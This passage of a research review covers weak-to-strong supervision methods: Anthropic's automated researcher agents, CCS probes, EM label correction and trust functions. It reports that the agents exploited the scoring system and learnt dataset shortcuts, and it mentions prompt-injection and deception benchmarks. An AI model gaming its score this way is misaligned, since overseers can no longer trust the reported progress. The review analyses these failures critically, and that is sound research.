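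Both choices make the poor results more convincing, because the unsupervised probes failed despite this help. They also make a good score only an upper limit on what a user without labels could expect. Using the easy comparisons to choose the direction would give a more realistic score, and the reversed probes would then count as failures.

In the prompting methods, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This probably matters for the maths problems, where a model that worked through a solution might rely less on the professor. Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether larger models are less easily distracted.

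The team did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, including weak-to-strong training. A student trained with OpenAI's confidence loss could have the same problem, because the loss strengthens whatever the student already predicts, which could be the professor's opinion. But weak labels carry some information about the right answer, which could counteract the distraction if the supervisor isn't distracted too. Researchers could test this by adding the professor's opinion first to the student's training prompts only, and then also to the text the supervisor reads. If the student followed the professor only in the second case, the supervisor's labels would be the source of the error. If it did so in both cases, the weak labels would not have been enough to overcome the distraction.

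## Anthropic's automated researchers and the transfer to a production model

Researchers can also combine a model's own consistency with weak labels, so each makes up for something the other lacks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026), AI agents found such a combination while searching for better ways to train a small model. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance gap. But when the team tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

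### Nine agents and one score

The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had to train Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion parameters) using labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion). The team prepared three tasks, each with one test set similar to the training data and one that differed from it.

| Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat responses | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
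| Judging whether a maths solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Judging whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents did their main search on the chat task. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code. The team removed the correct labels from these workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the held-out data.

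Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on the weak labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using a combined 800 hours of agent time at a total cost of about $18,000.

The comparison between agents and people is uneven because the researchers tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked more than twice the 336 hours that two people have between them in a week.

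According to Anthropic, the agents did better when each was given a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without this, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human researchers'.

### A CCS probe that checks the weak labels

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, joins probing to weak-to-strong training. It uses contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the strong model's activations to decide which weak labels the student should trust:

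1. Show the strong model each pair of responses in both orders, which takes the place of a statement and its negation. Train a CCS probe on each layer and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Decide which end of the probe's scale means "better" by choosing the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each example a weight that depends on whether the probe and the supervisor agree, and resample the training data so that examples with higher weights appear more often.
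4. Train the student on this data for one pass, with the supervisor's probabilities as targets.
5. Try small random changes to the student's trainable weights, and move towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the responses swap places.
6. Do all this with 16 random seeds and average the students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

For step 3, let c be the probe's confidence in its answer and s the supervisor's confidence in its label. Then

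weight = max(c, s) if they agree
weight = ε · min(c, s) if they disagree

where ε is a small number. Suppose c is 0.9 and s is 0.7. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the example gets a weight of 0.9. If they disagree and ε is 0.05, it gets 0.035 and almost disappears from the training data.

Step 5 needs no labels at all. If p₁ is the student's probability that the first response is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the responses swap places,

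score = [1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|] · |2p₁ − 1|

A student that gives 0.9 both times is favouring whichever response comes first, and it scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 prefers the same response both times and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. It would also score 0.8 if it gave 0.1 and then 0.9, so a consistent preference for the worse response scores just as high.

The weak labels show which end of the probe's scale means "better", provided that the supervisor is right more often than wrong and the probe has found the right property. The probe, in turn, can be used to check each weak label.

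But CCS tends to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. If the probe and the supervisor both favoured long responses, they would agree on the wrong label for many of the pairs where the longer response was worse. Those labels would get high weights, and step 5 could then make the student more confident in the same mistake.

The 0.93 also reflects the whole procedure, including the average over 16 students, so it's unclear how much the probe contributes. Giving every example the same weight while keeping the other steps would show this. EleutherAI had already tried the general idea of checking weak labels against activations, using probes to relabel or filter the labels.

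### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence about the right answer and estimates how reliable that evidence is. It first asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings of the prompt and showing the responses in both orders. The average preference gives each answer a starting probability, called the prior.

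The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, using the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree. It has no correct labels to learn from, so it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the strong model gives response A a probability of 0.75 and the supervisor chooses B. On examples like this one, the method estimates that the supervisor chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is

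(0.75 × 0.4) / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

The method therefore narrowly overrides the supervisor's choice. If the strong model had given A a probability of only 0.55, the result would be 0.22/0.58, or about 0.38, and the method would keep the supervisor's choice.

The student trains on these corrected probabilities. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors and correct the labels again, and repeats this once more. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation (EM).

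The method depends on the strong model's initial preference between responses. If the model confidently prefers the wrong response, the method may wrongly flag a correct weak label as an error. A very slight preference gives little basis for changing a label.

### Transfer to maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The team next applied two methods from the chat task to maths and code. They let themselves retune the settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half that. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on code.

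Wen and colleagues explain that the failed method relies heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. They don't name the method, but their description fits EM well.

Anthropic also tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as EM, which scored well below the best method on chat. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would transfer.

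The team attributes the poor result to the strong model's initial preferences between the two responses, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels, as in the example with a prior of 0.55. They suspect they asked the question badly, because the model had to answer with a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences.

This explanation is plausible. The internal coherence maximization (ICM) study, also led by Jiaxin Wen, got useful preference labels from the same Claude model by showing it many other labelled examples. That suggests the model had relevant knowledge that a one-letter answer might not bring out, although the two studies used different data.

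The team has not tested this explanation, and the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Repeating the trial with written reasoning before each answer would test it directly. If the strong model's preferences became clearer but the labels still didn't improve, the problem would have another cause.

Even if the explanation is right, the method is limited. Weak-to-strong training is meant to bring out knowledge that is hard to get by asking, so if it works only when a simple question already gets a good answer, it will help least in the cases it was designed for.

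The agents may also have discarded some methods only because the 4-billion-parameter model used in the search was too small. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed during the search, but the team thinks they might work on more capable models.

### How a test set becomes a validation set

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between methods and keep a separate test set for the final result. The agents could request unlimited scores on the test data and use them to decide what to try next. The test set, including its out-of-distribution part, therefore became a validation set.

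Selection of this kind inflates the best score. If 100 methods are equally good and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.125 above the true value on average. One round of selection can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the agents also built on their best-scoring runs, so the inflation could accumulate.

One of the simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. One of the researchers' baselines also selected confident labels, but no baseline scored above 0.23. The gap is somewhat suspicious. Either the researchers had left a lot of room for improvement, or repeated scoring accounts for part of the difference. The 0.94 on maths is better evidence for the best method, because the agents had developed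 that method on other data.

The agents also exploited the scoring system in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The team disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions stopped this behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of agent time.

A different problem came from shortcuts in the data. On maths, the agents noticed that the most common answer among the solutions to a problem was often correct. If six of ten solutions end in 42, marking those six correct and the others incorrect will often work, but it uses neither the supervisor's labels nor the strong model's knowledge. On code, the agents learnt to group solutions by the model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others.

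These shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution tests. Those tests had harder problems, but the shortcuts came from how the team had collected and labelled solutions, which had presumably stayed the same. The team had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for example by making half of the programs correct at every level of difficulty. They now recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

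In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) give PGR as an example of a measure that people designed and agents now optimise. They see a wider risk if agents start to design the measures too, because a flaw in one would affect all the later research that relies on it.

Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general weak-to-strong method could train agents to judge research that is hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can't directly measure whether training has generalised to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it, so they would need to predict generalisation from easier tasks. The transfer results show how difficult this could be, since a method with a PGR of 0.75 on maths made performance on code worse.

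### Trust functions and the distance between datasets

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also reports almost complete recovery, but with methods that people designed. The team trains a kind of correctness probe, a small neural network that uses the weak supervisor's activations at the end of its answer to predict whether the weak label is correct. The team trains it on a dataset with correct labels, uses it to score the supervisor's answers on another dataset, and trains the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

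Their measure, recovery, is different from PGR:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student trained on correct labels − untrained student)

In the multiple-choice tests, the supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6%. The largest student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4% without training, 86.0% after training on unfiltered weak labels, 87.1% with filtered weak labels and 87.0% with correct labels. Filtering therefore raised recovery from 87% to 101%. The PGR would be 0.78 for the untrained student and 0.97 for the student trained on unfiltered labels. Recovery is the more demanding measure here because it counts only the improvement over the untrained student.

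The performance of the student trained on correct labels is easier to match than it looks, because every student in a comparison trained on the same number of examples, at most 2,000 in the multiple-choice tests. A student with correct labels for the whole dataset might do better. The team also used correct labels to choose the number of examples, by counting how many questions the supervisor had answered correctly.

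The trust function's performance depended on how far the new data was from its training data. The supervisor in the table is Qwen3-0.6B, except on OMNI-MATH, where it is Qwen3-1.7B.

| Trained on | Applied to | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | OpenBookQA, science questions | 1.00 |
| MMLU | ARC, science questions (both levels) | 1.00 |
| MMLU | SciQ, science questions | 0.85 |
| MMLU | SocialIQA, questions about social situations | 0.76 |
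| MATH, competition maths | OMNI-MATH, harder competition maths | 0.83 |
| Chess puzzles | Other puzzles from the same source | 0.91 |
| Chess puzzles | Multiple-choice questions | 0.56 |

The near-perfect scores on OpenBookQA and ARC are suspicious, since the supervisor gets only 39% of OpenBookQA's test questions right. Overlap between the training data and these benchmarks could explain the scores. MMLU comes with an extra training set of about 100,000 questions, some taken from ARC and OpenBookQA, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report about the same size for their MMLU training data. If they used that set, the trust function had already been trained on the correct answers to many of the questions it was scoring. Retraining it without those questions would show whether overlap is the cause.

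SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the safer tests among the multiple-choice datasets. Filtering modestly raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on both, from 94.7% to 95.0% on SciQ and from 72.2% to 74.7% on SocialIQA.

A maths experiment with a different student is more impressive. Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on problems from MATH, after the trust function had been trained on the easier word problems in GSM8K. The student scored 45.8% before training. It scored 43.0% after training on unfiltered weak labels and 51.1% after training on filtered ones, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels. GSM8K and MATH are clearly different, but both consist of maths problems with short final answers.

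In the chess experiments, which involved no change of dataset, students trained on the filtered weak labels sometimes did better than those trained on correct ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles with the filtered weak labels and 39.9% with correct labels. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles. When the team kept those puzzles but replaced the weak labels with correct ones, the student solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

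The clearest limit of trust functions is the fall to 0.56 between chess and multiple-choice questions. A trust function needs correct labels from a task of the same form, which may not exist for work that people can't check. It also reads the supervisor's activations, which a human supervisor doesn't have. The agents' CCS method avoids both problems because it reads the student's activations and needs no correct labels.

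### Searching on several benchmarks at once

In August 2026, Anthropic applied its automated researchers to problems that existing benchmarks measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of one, at the same time. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

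Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

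The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the production-scale result with Claude Sonnet 4, but the problem was easier in one respect, because the agents could measure the behaviour they wanted to change. The search also optimised the score on the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, so an audit not used in the search would be a fairer test.
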